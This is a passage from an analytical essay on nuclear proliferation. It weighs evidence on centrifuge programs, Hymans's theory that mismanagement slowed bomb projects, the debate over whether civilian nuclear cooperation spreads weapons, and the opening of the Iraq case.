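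Rich countries have struggled with centrifuges too. Kemp told his students that almost all of a large Japanese centrifuge plant broke after a while because its engineers kept repeating a mistake that shortened the machines' lives. He puts Brazil in the same position. In the United States, a plan for more than 11,000 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, had run into serious technical and financial trouble by 2012. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three countries wanted plants that would run for years, and Piketon also had to make commercial sense. A government that wants a few bombs can accept an inefficient plant that wears out, but it still has to replace the machines that fail, and a country with few skilled workshops will do so slowly.

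Jenkins asked in 2014 whether the United States and the European Union needed Iran to make a dramatic cut in its 19,000 centrifuges, if restrictions on technology could never be more than a hurdle. No agreement could take away Iran's knowledge of how to build the machines. But a country that has dismantled thousands of centrifuges must rebuild and reinstall them before using them, and other governments may notice.

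### Hidden programs

Kemp also argues that outsiders may well not notice a centrifuge program. A centrifuge plant is small, uses little power and gives off almost nothing that an outsider could detect. In his lecture he listed how long programs had escaped American intelligence. China's went undetected for roughly 21 years and Libya's for 16. North Korea began tinkering with centrifuges around 1984 and revealed its program itself 26 years later. American officials did not conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after its first plant, although Zippe had described the Soviet work to them in 1957. That delay had less to do with the difficulty of detecting centrifuges than with the analysts, many of whom assumed that the Soviets used gaseous diffusion because the Americans did.

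Secrecy weakens the case for denial, because other governments can't use the time they gain if they don't know about the program.

Yet the same list is evidence against the idea that centrifuges are quick to build. Libya stayed hidden for 16 years partly because its program was doing so little, and it never produced a weapon. If two years of research were the main obstacle, several of these governments should have had highly enriched uranium long before anyone discovered their programs. Export controls also contributed to the exposures. According to Kemp, the Americans discovered Iran's program around 1991 because they were watching people involved in it and in Pakistan's. The public learned of it in 2002. Intelligence agencies can track the suppliers, middlemen and shipments of a government that has to buy illegally, but they have much less to follow if it builds everything itself.

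### What the successes leave open

A country that succeeded alone may still have taken years longer than it would have with a foreign design and some advisers, so even a list of 13 or 14 unaided successes is compatible with a long delay, a short one or none. Kemp has strong evidence against the belief that controls can stop a competent government, and MIT News reported his finding as one about whether existing policies would have stopped past programs. According to Jenkins, Kemp also thinks that controls force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time on troubleshooting, which means that controls do slow them down.

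Buyers' behaviour suggests that saving time matters to them. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the same countries and Iraq, claims that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves. Buying abroad doesn't prove this, since people often buy things they could make. But these governments paid smugglers and risked exposure for technology that, on Kemp's account, a few engineers could have developed in a couple of years. Either they didn't know how easy it was, or it wasn't that easy for them, or they thought the time saved was worth the risk.

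*The threat of nuclear proliferation*, which updates data from the political scientist Jacques Hymans, shows that newer bomb projects have been slower and failed more often than older ones. If building a bomb has become easier, the trend should be the reverse. Neither Kemp nor the defenders of export controls can easily explain it by technology alone. Tighter controls might account for some of it, and so might bad management.

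The best evidence for Kemp's view would be a country with little industry that built a working plant under today's controls, without foreign designs, advisers or specialised parts, in about the time that assisted programs have taken. None of the five states he named in 2025 as having moved towards enrichment (Iraq, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and North Korea) fits, since all of them got technology from abroad. Such a case may never turn up, because a government that can find a supplier will usually use one. Without one, the evidence would have to come from the programs' own records of whether their engineers were mostly waiting for foreign parts or struggling with problems of their own making. If they were mostly struggling with their own problems, Kemp is right that suppliers had little left to withhold.

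## The view that slow programs were badly run

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argues that engineers in slow programs were mostly struggling with problems their own governments had made. He starts from the fact that newer bomb projects have been slower and have failed more often than older ones.

His evidence is a chart of 17 countries that decided to build a nuclear weapon. The years in the table run to the first weapon for countries that succeeded and to the end of the project for those that gave up.

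| Country | Project begun | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | weapon | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | weapon | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | weapon | 6 |
| France | 1954 | weapon | 6 |
| China | 1955 | weapon | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | weapon | 15 |
| India | 1964 | weapon | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | weapon | 18 |
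| South Africa | 1974 | weapon | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | weapon | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | undecided when Hymans wrote | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking 53 years in total, an average of 7.6, which Hymans gives as about seven. Of the ten begun from 1970 onwards, three succeeded, taking 5 years (South Africa), 18 years and 29 years (North Korea), an average of 17.3. Without North Korea the average falls to 11.5, and South Africa was faster than five of the seven early projects. An average of three such different numbers is a poor guide to how long a typical project takes.

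The evidence that the success rate fell is stronger. If a project's date had nothing to do with its outcome, all seven early projects would have succeeded about 0.6 percent of the time, because only 120 of the 19,448 ways to pick seven projects from the 17 include no failures. But projects weren't always abandoned because the engineers couldn't finish them. South Korea gave up under American pressure, and Syria's project apparently ended when Israel bombed the reactor site in 2007.

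### Dating a project

Hymans took most of his dates from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. A project starts when a government decides to pursue a bomb, so mere exploration doesn't count. It succeeds when the state first tests a bomb successfully or, in rare cases, has usable weapons without having tested one.

Hymans made four changes to the data. He removed Argentina, because his own research had persuaded him that it never had a weapons project. He added Syria, whose project became known only in 2007, and Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974 but never got one. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009, because he regards its 2006 test as a failure. Undoing the four changes would leave three successes in nine later projects, with an average of 16.3 years, so the changes didn't create the trend. Hymans says other lists show the trend too. Bleek's *When Did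 (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* likewise counts 17 countries that launched programs and ten that acquired weapons.

The choice of milestone matters more. Koch's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates the start of Pakistan's program to 1972, as Hymans does. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium in 1983 and tested a device without weapons-grade material that year. It had weapons that aircraft could deliver in 1986 and probably ones that missiles could deliver in 1989, and it held full nuclear tests in 1998. Pakistan therefore took 11, 14, 17 or 26 years, depending on what counts as getting the bomb, compared with Hymans's figure of 18. The best date for judging export controls is the earliest, 1983, when Pakistan first had the fissile material, seven years before Hymans's end date.

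A late starting date can also make a project look faster than it was. Hymans notes that only India had ready access to separated fissile material when it launched its project, so its ten years leave out the step that usually takes longest. Israel's 15 years may be too many, since Kroenig dates its first weapon to 1967, which would make the total nine years and lower the early average to 6.7. Head starts don't explain the slowdown, because most of the later projects belonged to countries that had already run a research reactor for years, unlike the first three nuclear powers.

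### Why governments get in the way

Most of the early projects belonged to developed countries and most of the later ones to developing countries. In *Botching the Bomb*, an article based on his book, Hymans (2012) thinks the important difference is the quality of the civil service. He borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, officials work by rules, and a politician who overrules experts on a technical question faces consequences. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a ruler governs through personal patronage, and officials expect him to interfere. Real countries fall somewhere between the two.

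According to Hymans, scientists and engineers work well when managers give them ample resources, let them control their own work and appeal to their national pride. Rulers who depend on patronage tend to rely on greed and fear. Their scientists learn to avoid attention, promise what they can't deliver and blame each other, as he says happened in Iraq in the late 1980s. A ruler who badly wants a bomb interferes more, which can slow the project down.

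Such rulers may also be unable to tell an expert from a fraud. In 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his secret laboratory had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Its director, the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter, had no peer-reviewed publications and had misread his own experiment. Perón lost the support of Argentina's established physicists by backing Richter.

Wealth doesn't explain the pattern. In *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, Hymans reports that the countries that built a bomb were on average poorer when they started than those that failed. He finds a closer link with the quality of government. The correlation between an index of government capacity and his measure of project efficiency is −0.57, presumably negative because better-governed countries needed fewer years. (The book printed 0.77, an error he later corrected.) A correlation of that size would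 mean the index accounts for roughly a third of the variation between projects. Hymans calls the measure very crude and doesn't rely on it. The United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel, yet its project was the fastest of all.

Koch found some support for a related idea in her own data on every nuclear weapons program. Governments were more likely to decide to speed up a program if their nuclear agency was more independent, and less likely if civilian control over the military was weak. But she measured only these decisions, which don't always make a program faster.

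War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues that personalist dictators weaken state institutions to keep power, and then lack the means to manage a complicated program. If so, their scientists might fail even when the ruler leaves them alone.

### The Chinese exception

Hymans studied China because it looked like a counterexample to his theory. In the 1950s it was poor, isolated and led by Mao Zedong, who distrusted bureaucracy. Yet China tested a bomb nine years after starting its program, three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and valued expertise above political reliability. Nie described himself as a servant of the experts. He could protect them because the Communist Party was still a working institution, and a faction around President Liu Shaoqi could sometimes restrain Mao.

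China tested its bomb in 1964, two years before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution. If Nie had only met his target, the project would have been unfinished when the upheaval began, and Hymans doubts that China would have had a bomb by the end of the Cultural Revolution. The nuclear submarine project, which was still under way, fared badly in those years, when leading nuclear scientists ended up working on pig farms.

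China was also denied technology when it lost its Soviet supplier in 1960, but it still finished early. Good management seems to have made up for any harm the withdrawal did, although China kept what it had already received.

Not everyone is convinced. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, three scholars review Hymans's book and he replies. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, points out that Mao's bomb project faced more political interference than Saddam Hussein's, and that Iraq's scientists achieved little in the years when Saddam left them alone. He also asks why China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two more decades after Mao. Hymans answers that institutions don't determine the outcome and that exceptional people can sometimes overcome them.

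That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can credit a gifted manager when a badly governed state succeeds and blame the state when it fails. The historians who judge how well a project was managed also already know how it turned out. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, is right to separate the modest claim that management matters, which the cases illustrate, from the book's far more ambitious general theory of project efficiency.

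### Whether the controls came too late

Hymans gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty regime some credit for the slowdown, but not most of it, mainly because of the timing. He writes that everyone agrees the regime's safeguards, inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s, and by then the slowdown was some twenty years old. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies, for example, did not know the scale of Iraq's project until after the 1991 war.

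By Hymans's dates, nine projects began between 1970 and the end of 1991, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list. By then, two countries had succeeded (South Africa and Pakistan), four had stopped (South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Iraq) and three were still trying (Libya, North Korea and Iran). Two successes in nine is far worse than the earlier seven in seven, so Hymans is right that the success rate fell before the controls tightened. The evidence that successful projects had slowed is much weaker, because Pakistan was then the only slow success. North Korea's project, which raises the later average most, spent 17 of its 29 years under the stricter rules.

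The earlier controls were not negligible either. Suppliers drew up the trigger list and the first Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines in the 1970s, when the slowdown began, and governments pressed one another over particular sales. Hymans himself accepts that the regime closed "the most straightforward pathways to the bomb." Controls can do that even when some goods get through. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant around 1960, and a buyer who has to assemble the same facilities from smuggled parts will probably take longer, however good the managers are.

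Kroenig's list of recipients weakens the argument that a lack of help caused the slowdown. Only two of the seven early projects, China's and Israel's, received what he calls sensitive assistance, compared with six of the ten later ones (Pakistan, Iraq, Brazil, Iran, Libya and North Korea). Some of the help came late, but the later group still received more help and did worse. This fits what Hymans told *The Diplomat* (Keck 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*), that well-run projects can benefit greatly from foreign assistance but badly run ones are less able to use it.

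Suppliers also distrusted most of the countries Hymans considers badly governed, so either bad government or that distrust could explain their slow progress. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the McAllister roundtable, complains that the case studies on Iraq and China don't fully examine rival explanations, so they may persuade readers that management matters without showing how much. He suggests, for instance, that Brazil's project may have lagged because the country came to feel safer. Hymans replies that he included only governments that had committed themselves to a bomb, and that their enthusiasm had mixed effects. He agrees that researchers should now try to measure the effect of management against the alternatives.

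### Separating management from denial

There may be no single correct way to divide a delay among its causes. Suppose a program would take the following numbers of years under different conditions (the figures are invented).

| | Suppliers sell | Suppliers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 6 | 8 |
| Badly run | 12 | 20 |

Denial delays the well-run program by two years and the badly run one by eight. The badly run program that is denied technology takes 14 years longer than the well-run program that is not. It is equally correct to attribute two of those years to denial and 12 to management, by counting denial first, or eight to denial and six to management, by counting management first.

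Denial and bad management plausibly reinforce each other in this way. Engineers have to improvise to replace a missing part, and they do this badly when they are frightened or divided. Hymans says that Iraq's program came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, as a buyer is likely to do when reputable firms turn it away. Denial may also cause some of the mismanagement. A government that must hide its program keeps it away from the institutions that would normally check the experts' claims, and Kampani thinks such checks are essential to quality control.

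Researchers would need programs in all four boxes of the table to separate the causes. The hardest kind to find is a badly run program with a willing supplier. Libya comes closest, because it bought a complete enrichment kit from the Khan network in 1997 and had made almost no progress when it gave up in 2003. This supports Hymans's view, although six years is less time than the average early project needed.

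Comparisons within one country would be more informative. Kampani asks why Iraq succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons if its form of government ruined its nuclear project. Those weapons may be easier to make, so it would be fairer to compare a nuclear program with an equally difficult civilian project for which the same government could buy everything it wanted. If both ran equally late, management would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also study programs that changed managers while the export rules stayed much the same, as Iraq's did in 1987, or that lost a supplier but kept their managers, as China's did in 1960. In either case, they would need a way to measure management that didn't depend on how the program turned out. Hymans calls the lack of good measures of state institutions a critical bottleneck.

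If the two causes do reinforce each other, Hymans's theory implies that suppliers have more reason to refuse technology to badly run states than he suggests, because those states would lose the most time. Refusal would delay well-run countries least. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, gives Japan and South Korea as examples of countries that could succeed fairly quickly if they decided to build a bomb.

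## Whether civilian nuclear cooperation raises the risk of weapons

Japan and South Korea could build a bomb fairly quickly because they have large civilian nuclear industries, which they developed with foreign help, but neither has done so. Civilian nuclear cooperation, the transfer of nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes, may make it easier for a country to build a weapon. It may also make the country dependent on suppliers who don't want it to build one. Kroenig did not count reactors, uranium mining or scientific exchanges as sensitive assistance. If such help also spreads weapons, export controls that concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing are too narrow, but refusing it would be a mistake if it discourages countries from building weapons.

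### The temptation argument

Matthew Fuhrmann makes the fullest case that civilian nuclear help spreads weapons. For *Spreading Temptation*, he assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons program and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. This included help that many people regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concludes that no kind of nuclear help is "proliferation-proof."

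Fuhrmann argues in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008) that civilian nuclear cooperation gives a country a nuclear bureaucracy and trained scientists, which make its leaders more willing to start a weapons program. The scientists and equipment then make the program easier to complete. This can happen even if the government did not want a bomb when it signed the agreement. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to fuel it, for purposes that were peaceful at the time.

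Threats matter in this account because they supply the motive. A frightened government with no nuclear industry has to begin from nothing, whereas one that already employs nuclear engineers has less left to do, so a smaller danger might persuade it. A hazard model of the kind Kroenig used can express this with an extra term:

hazard = (baseline hazard) × e^(b₁ × cooperation + b₂ × threat + b₃ × cooperation × threat)

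Suppose that cooperation alone multiplies a country's yearly chance of starting a program by 1.5 and a dangerous enemy alone multiplies it by 3 (the figures are invented). If the interaction term b₃ is zero, a country with both has 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times the chance. If e^b₃ is 2, it has 9 times the chance. Fuhrmann claims, in effect, that b₃ is positive. If he is right, refusing peaceful technology would do the most good in countries with dangerous enemies.

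His article led to a published exchange with four scholars, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's data on help with reactors had suggested the opposite of the article's finding.

### Who gets the help

In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments use civilian nuclear cooperation to strengthen their allies, befriend the enemies of their enemies and support fellow democracies. These choices bias comparisons of countries with and without such help in different directions. An enemy's enemy faces a threat and might have wanted a bomb even without civilian help, which would make cooperation look more dangerous than it is. An ally of a nuclear power has less need of a bomb, so cooperation with allies will look safer than it would be elsewhere.

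The dissertation also finds that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced the weapons were less likely. Some of the link between agreements and successful bomb programs could therefore exist because the programs attracted the help.

*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* uses a mathematical model to explain why suppliers who oppose the spread of weapons might still provide nuclear assistance. In the model, a donor offers a state something in return for giving up the bomb, but doesn't know how competent the state's scientists are. A state with competent scientists can get a bomb sooner, so it will hold out for more. Technical assistance weakens the donor's bargaining position by bringing the state closer to a bomb, but it also lets the donor see how good the scientists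 are and adjust its offer. Sometimes the donor gains more from this information than it loses in bargaining power.

Technical help can also mislead the donor. Suppose a donor is 80 percent sure that a state is competent, and that a competent state would forgo the bomb for a concession worth 10 while an incompetent one would accept 2 (again, invented figures). Without further information, the donor offers 10 and the state builds no bomb. Now suppose the donor gives technical help first and misjudges the state's competence one time in ten. In 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent of cases, a competent state will look incompetent. If the donor then offers only 2, the state refuses and builds the weapon. The help has caused a bomb that would not otherwise exist, mainly by misinforming the donor.

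The model is theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how often governments have acted this way. But if some have, they deliberately helped states that were already considering a bomb, and a researcher would find a correlation between agreements and weapons programs even where the help contributed little.

### Counting power reactors

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, disputes the link between nuclear power programs and weapons in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a power program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks it also makes one politically harder, because it attracts foreign attention and gives other governments something to cut off. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel. He is arguing against most of the recent statistical literature, including Fuhrmann's work and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking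 Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which linked the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle (the steps that include enrichment and reprocessing) to a higher risk that the recipient would seek weapons.

For each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether each country had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. The data start in 1954 because the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid that year. He used the one-year gap to avoid counting reactors that a government ordered because of its weapons program. The numbers of programs in the table are calculated from his published rates.

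| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programs begun | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The result depends on whether a power program is counted from the start of construction or from when a reactor is working. Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons program, while countries with a reactor working or under construction were two and a half times as likely. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level. The 780 country-years in the third row produced four weapons programs, and at the fourth row's rate they would have produced between one and two. The rough 95 percent range for the ratio,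 calculated from these counts, is 0.8 to about 8. The raw figures are therefore compatible both with no effect and with one as large as Kroenig's estimate for sensitive help.

Miller then ran nine models to control for other differences between the countries, using three measures of a power program and three sets of controls. In seven of them, countries with a power program were less likely to pursue weapons, but none of the nine estimates was statistically significant. The two positive estimates both come from the broadest measure, which counts reactors under construction. With controls for income and industry, having a power program by that measure was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of pursuing weapons, compared with 7.24 times for having a basic industrial capacity. This is good reason to think most of the raw difference arises because industrial countries are the ones that build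 reactors.

He left out controls such as cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and NPT membership because a power program might lead to weapons through them, and controlling for them would hide part of the effect he was looking for (post-treatment bias). This choice favours his opponents, and he got much the same answer when he added treaty membership and other measures of nuclear capacity.

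Miller concedes that his tests have little power to detect an effect because there are only 15 programs to study. He argues that this would be a serious worry if his estimates were large, positive and imprecise, but most are small and negative. That is a good answer for operating reactors, but a weaker one for the broadest measure before controls, where the estimate is large, positive and imprecise. He points out that this estimate comes close to statistical significance only if the data include Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began. But excluding Iran lowers the estimate only from about 2.7 times the odds to about 2.1 times. It mainly makes the estimate less certain, as one would expect after removing a quarter of the cases.

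An operating reactor is also a late sign of the process Fuhrmann describes, because engineers train and agencies acquire budgets years before a reactor produces electricity. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating eleven months after the government launched its weapons program, so on Miller's strictest measure Pakistan had no power reactor when it decided to pursue nuclear weapons. Argentina was the only country that had one at that stage, and Hymans doubts that Argentina ever had a weapons project.

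### Agreements without reactors

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts signed nuclear cooperation agreements. Varnum explains in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* that an American agreement is a framework for later transfers and does not itself authorise any, so companies still need an export licence for what they sell. Miller counts reactors on which construction has at least begun, and leaves out research reactors, training and other forms of cooperation.

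According to Miller, 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor between 1945 and 2003. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) appear in Miller's study as states that pursued nuclear weapons without a power program. If their agreements came before their weapons programs, they support Fuhrmann's case, since they received peaceful cooperation and then sought a bomb. Either way, they support Miller's argument that states seeking a bomb don't need nuclear power.

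None of the five succeeded, which fits the idea that limited cooperation can encourage a government to try for a bomb without giving it the means to finish. But Israel bombed Syria's reactor and Iraq lost a war, so a lack of reactors may not explain all five failures.

Miller suggests a similar way to reconcile the findings. Ending a cooperation agreement or technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency does the recipient little harm, whereas losing fuel for its power stations could severely damage its economy. Small-scale help might therefore raise the risk while large power programs don't. That would be an uncomfortable result for suppliers, who usually consider a research reactor or a training course safer to provide.

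Miller and Fuhrmann still disagree about nuclear power, however. Miller reports that Fuhrmann's book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), separates the agreements by type and still finds that those about nuclear power raise the likelihood of pursuit. Researchers could test whether the reactors or the agreements matter by comparing countries that signed and built, countries that signed but never built, and countries that did neither, using one set of dates for all weapons programs. If the risk is concentrated among countries that signed but never built, Miller is right about nuclear power and Fuhrmann is right about cooperation. If countries that signed and built also have a much higher risk than those that did neither, after controlling for industry and threats, Miller is wrong. Even this comparison could mislead, because reactor deals may be more likely to fall through when a government has something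 to hide. The most useful cases would be countries that lost a reactor for reasons unrelated to security, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

### Getting the bomb, and getting close to it

Miller also looked at how many of the 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954 acquired them. Four of the nine with power programs did (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), compared with three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). With so few cases, the difference between 44 percent and 37.5 percent is negligible.

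The results depend heavily on North Korea, which is a doubtful case. An international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the next year. If that counts as a power program, the success rate of weapons programs becomes 50 percent in countries with a power program and 28.5 percent in those without. Under Bleek's list of weapons programs, the rates are 50 percent with a power program and 60 percent without, but counting North Korea as having one changes them to 55 and 50 percent. Since reclassifying one country can reverse the comparison, these rates are not a sound basis for policy.

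These comparisons also don't measure how quickly countries got the bomb. A power program might have helped France or India build one several years sooner without changing the success rates.

They also leave out countries that stop just short of acquiring weapons. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear power programs. He answers that such countries can't start a nuclear war and that political pressure is a large part of why they stopped there. Both points are reasonable. But the main purpose of denial is to keep states far from having fissile material, and a country that already runs a reprocessing plant has completed the slowest step. If its government changed its mind, other countries would have less time to react. So civilian cooperation may leave the number of nuclear powers unchanged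 and still remove much of the warning time that export controls are supposed to provide.

### Attracting suspicion

Miller explains his results partly by arguing that a power program makes a hidden weapons program easier to notice. The power program's managers buy constantly from foreign firms, its reactors and scientists give intelligence agencies something to watch, and inspectors usually visit the site. He tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons.

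| American assessment of the weapons program | Country had a power program | Country had none |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated it | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| About right | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| Overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |

American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a nuclear weapons program in a country with power reactors, but they were hardly any more likely to be right, because they overestimated more often. They seem to have been more suspicious of these countries rather than better informed about them. Suspicion may be good enough for a government trying to prevent a bomb, because an exaggerated fear will still prompt it to act. But these results are weak evidence that analysts discovered more, and Miller warns that officials don't choose at random which assessments to declassify.

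Countries pursuing nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a power program, compared with 8.9 percent if they did not. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan each tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology, citing plans for nuclear power. American officials opposed every deal, and each time they either stopped at least part of the export or secured stronger safeguards. A government that wants to avoid such attention may do better without a power program. Israel had none, and built its reactor and reprocessing plant in secret. If Kemp is right that a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide, refusing to sell power reactors to a suspect country could push it towards a program that is harder to find.

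### Supply as leverage

Miller's other explanation is that a country with power reactors has more to lose. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Sweden, for example, came to depend on American nuclear supplies. It set up its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s to generate electricity and produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and making weapons with them would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. The fuel would have to come from the United States and would bring American inspections, and Washington was keeping the price low partly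 to encourage such choices. Miller considers dependence on American supplies a significant reason, among several, that Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb.

Union Carbide had thought Sweden could build its own centrifuge plant, so refusing to sell it enrichment technology could not have stopped the country for long. Selling it cheap fuel may have worked better.

Taiwan and South Korea came to depend on imports after their weapons programs had started. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it dropped a planned reprocessing plant. Both countries ended their weapons programs in the late 1970s. Both also relied on American military protection, which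 Washington threatened to withdraw, so their dependence on nuclear imports was not the only reason they stopped. Miller admits that friendly states like these are easy cases for his argument.

In the four countries that acquired weapons alongside power programs, the threat of sanctions was missing or unconvincing. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities. A supplier's leverage depends on its willingness to stop supplying, so the supplier still relies on denial, but at a later date.

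In *Supply to Deny*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons makes a broader claim for the leverage that comes from supplying nuclear technology. After India's test in 1974, most major suppliers required recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, above all the NPT. Her case studies show that the offer of technology persuaded governments to join. Joining strengthens the whole system and makes it harder for members to change their minds later. Fuhrmann's figures don't capture this benefit, because they don't distinguish a country that joined the treaty in return for reactors and was never tempted afterwards from one that never wanted a bomb.

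But joining the treaty did not always mean forgoing weapons, since Iraq and North Korea were both members while they worked on them. Gibbons's account is also hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's finding that countries that had promised not to build weapons were less likely to receive technology. The two may cover different periods, because the agreements he studies go back to 1950 and the suppliers she studies tightened their terms only after 1974. But if suppliers were still rewarding countries that had made no such promise, as the United States did when it agreed in 2008 to sell nuclear fuel and reactor parts to India, the incentive to join was weaker than she suggests.

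Turkey is a clearer example of what a supplier can obtain. Varnum writes that the United States held back a cooperation agreement until 2008, when it was satisfied that Turkey had improved its export controls, including catch-all rules for unlisted goods. Turkish nationals had by then turned up in the Khan network, so the improvement mattered. She is convinced that Turkey would have refused an agreement that made it permanently give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted that condition. If the United States demanded it of everyone, some buyers would go to Russia or France, which asked for less.

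The United States has lost leverage as a nuclear supplier. About 60 reactors were under construction around the world in 2017, and American companies had won export sales for only four of them. An American threat to withhold fuel or reactors, like the one that worried officials in Taipei in 1977, would now be much weaker unless Russia, China, France and South Korea made it too. Miller thinks that Washington could still threaten a country's trade, finance or military aid, and could press other suppliers to cut it off, as it did with Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement.

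## Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the best-documented case of a country that tried to build a bomb in secret, because it lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let inspectors in. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, notes that no other country has described its hidden nuclear purchases in such detail. The fullest record is the IAEA's consolidated report of October 1997, which the UN Security Council published as *Note du Secrétaire général* (1997). Iraq is also a good test of export controls because, within one decade, it tried almost every known way of enriching uranium and got much more foreign help with some methods than with others.

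### From Osirak to a secret program

In the 1970s Iraq could buy most of what it wanted openly. France supplied the Osirak research reactor and the Soviet Union supplied another, both with highly enriched uranium as fuel. Kroenig dates Italy's help with reprocessing to 1976. Between 1979 and 1982 Iraq also bought natural uranium from Italy, Portugal, Niger and Brazil. The NPT required Iraq to report these purchases to the IAEA, but Iraq concealed the Brazilian uranium and half of what it bought from Niger.

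Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Albright writes that Iraq had planned to use the reactor to make plutonium covertly. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons program until the strike triggered one. Both may be right, because a government can buy a reactor to keep the option of a bomb without having organised a project to build one. Critics of the strike add that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had cheated.

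Saddam Hussein responded to the strike by promising Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, ten times as many scientists and as much money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the strike led Iraq to start a weapons program but left it with a harder and slower route to a weapon. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes that such attacks may halt a program for a while and then drive it underground.

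A bombing is not supply-side denial, so any delay it caused Iraq does not count as an effect of export controls. But the strike is the starting point for measuring the effect of denial. At the end of 1981 Iraq had money, scientists and a new determination to build a bomb, and it had to decide how to get the fissile material.

### How the inspectors found out

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up everything connected with nuclear weapons. In April 1991 Iraq replied that it had nothing of the kind. When the first inspectors arrived in May, one of their main aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge program, according to the IAEA. They found a vast program based on electromagnetic separation, a method from the 1940s. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls this the biggest shock of the inspections.

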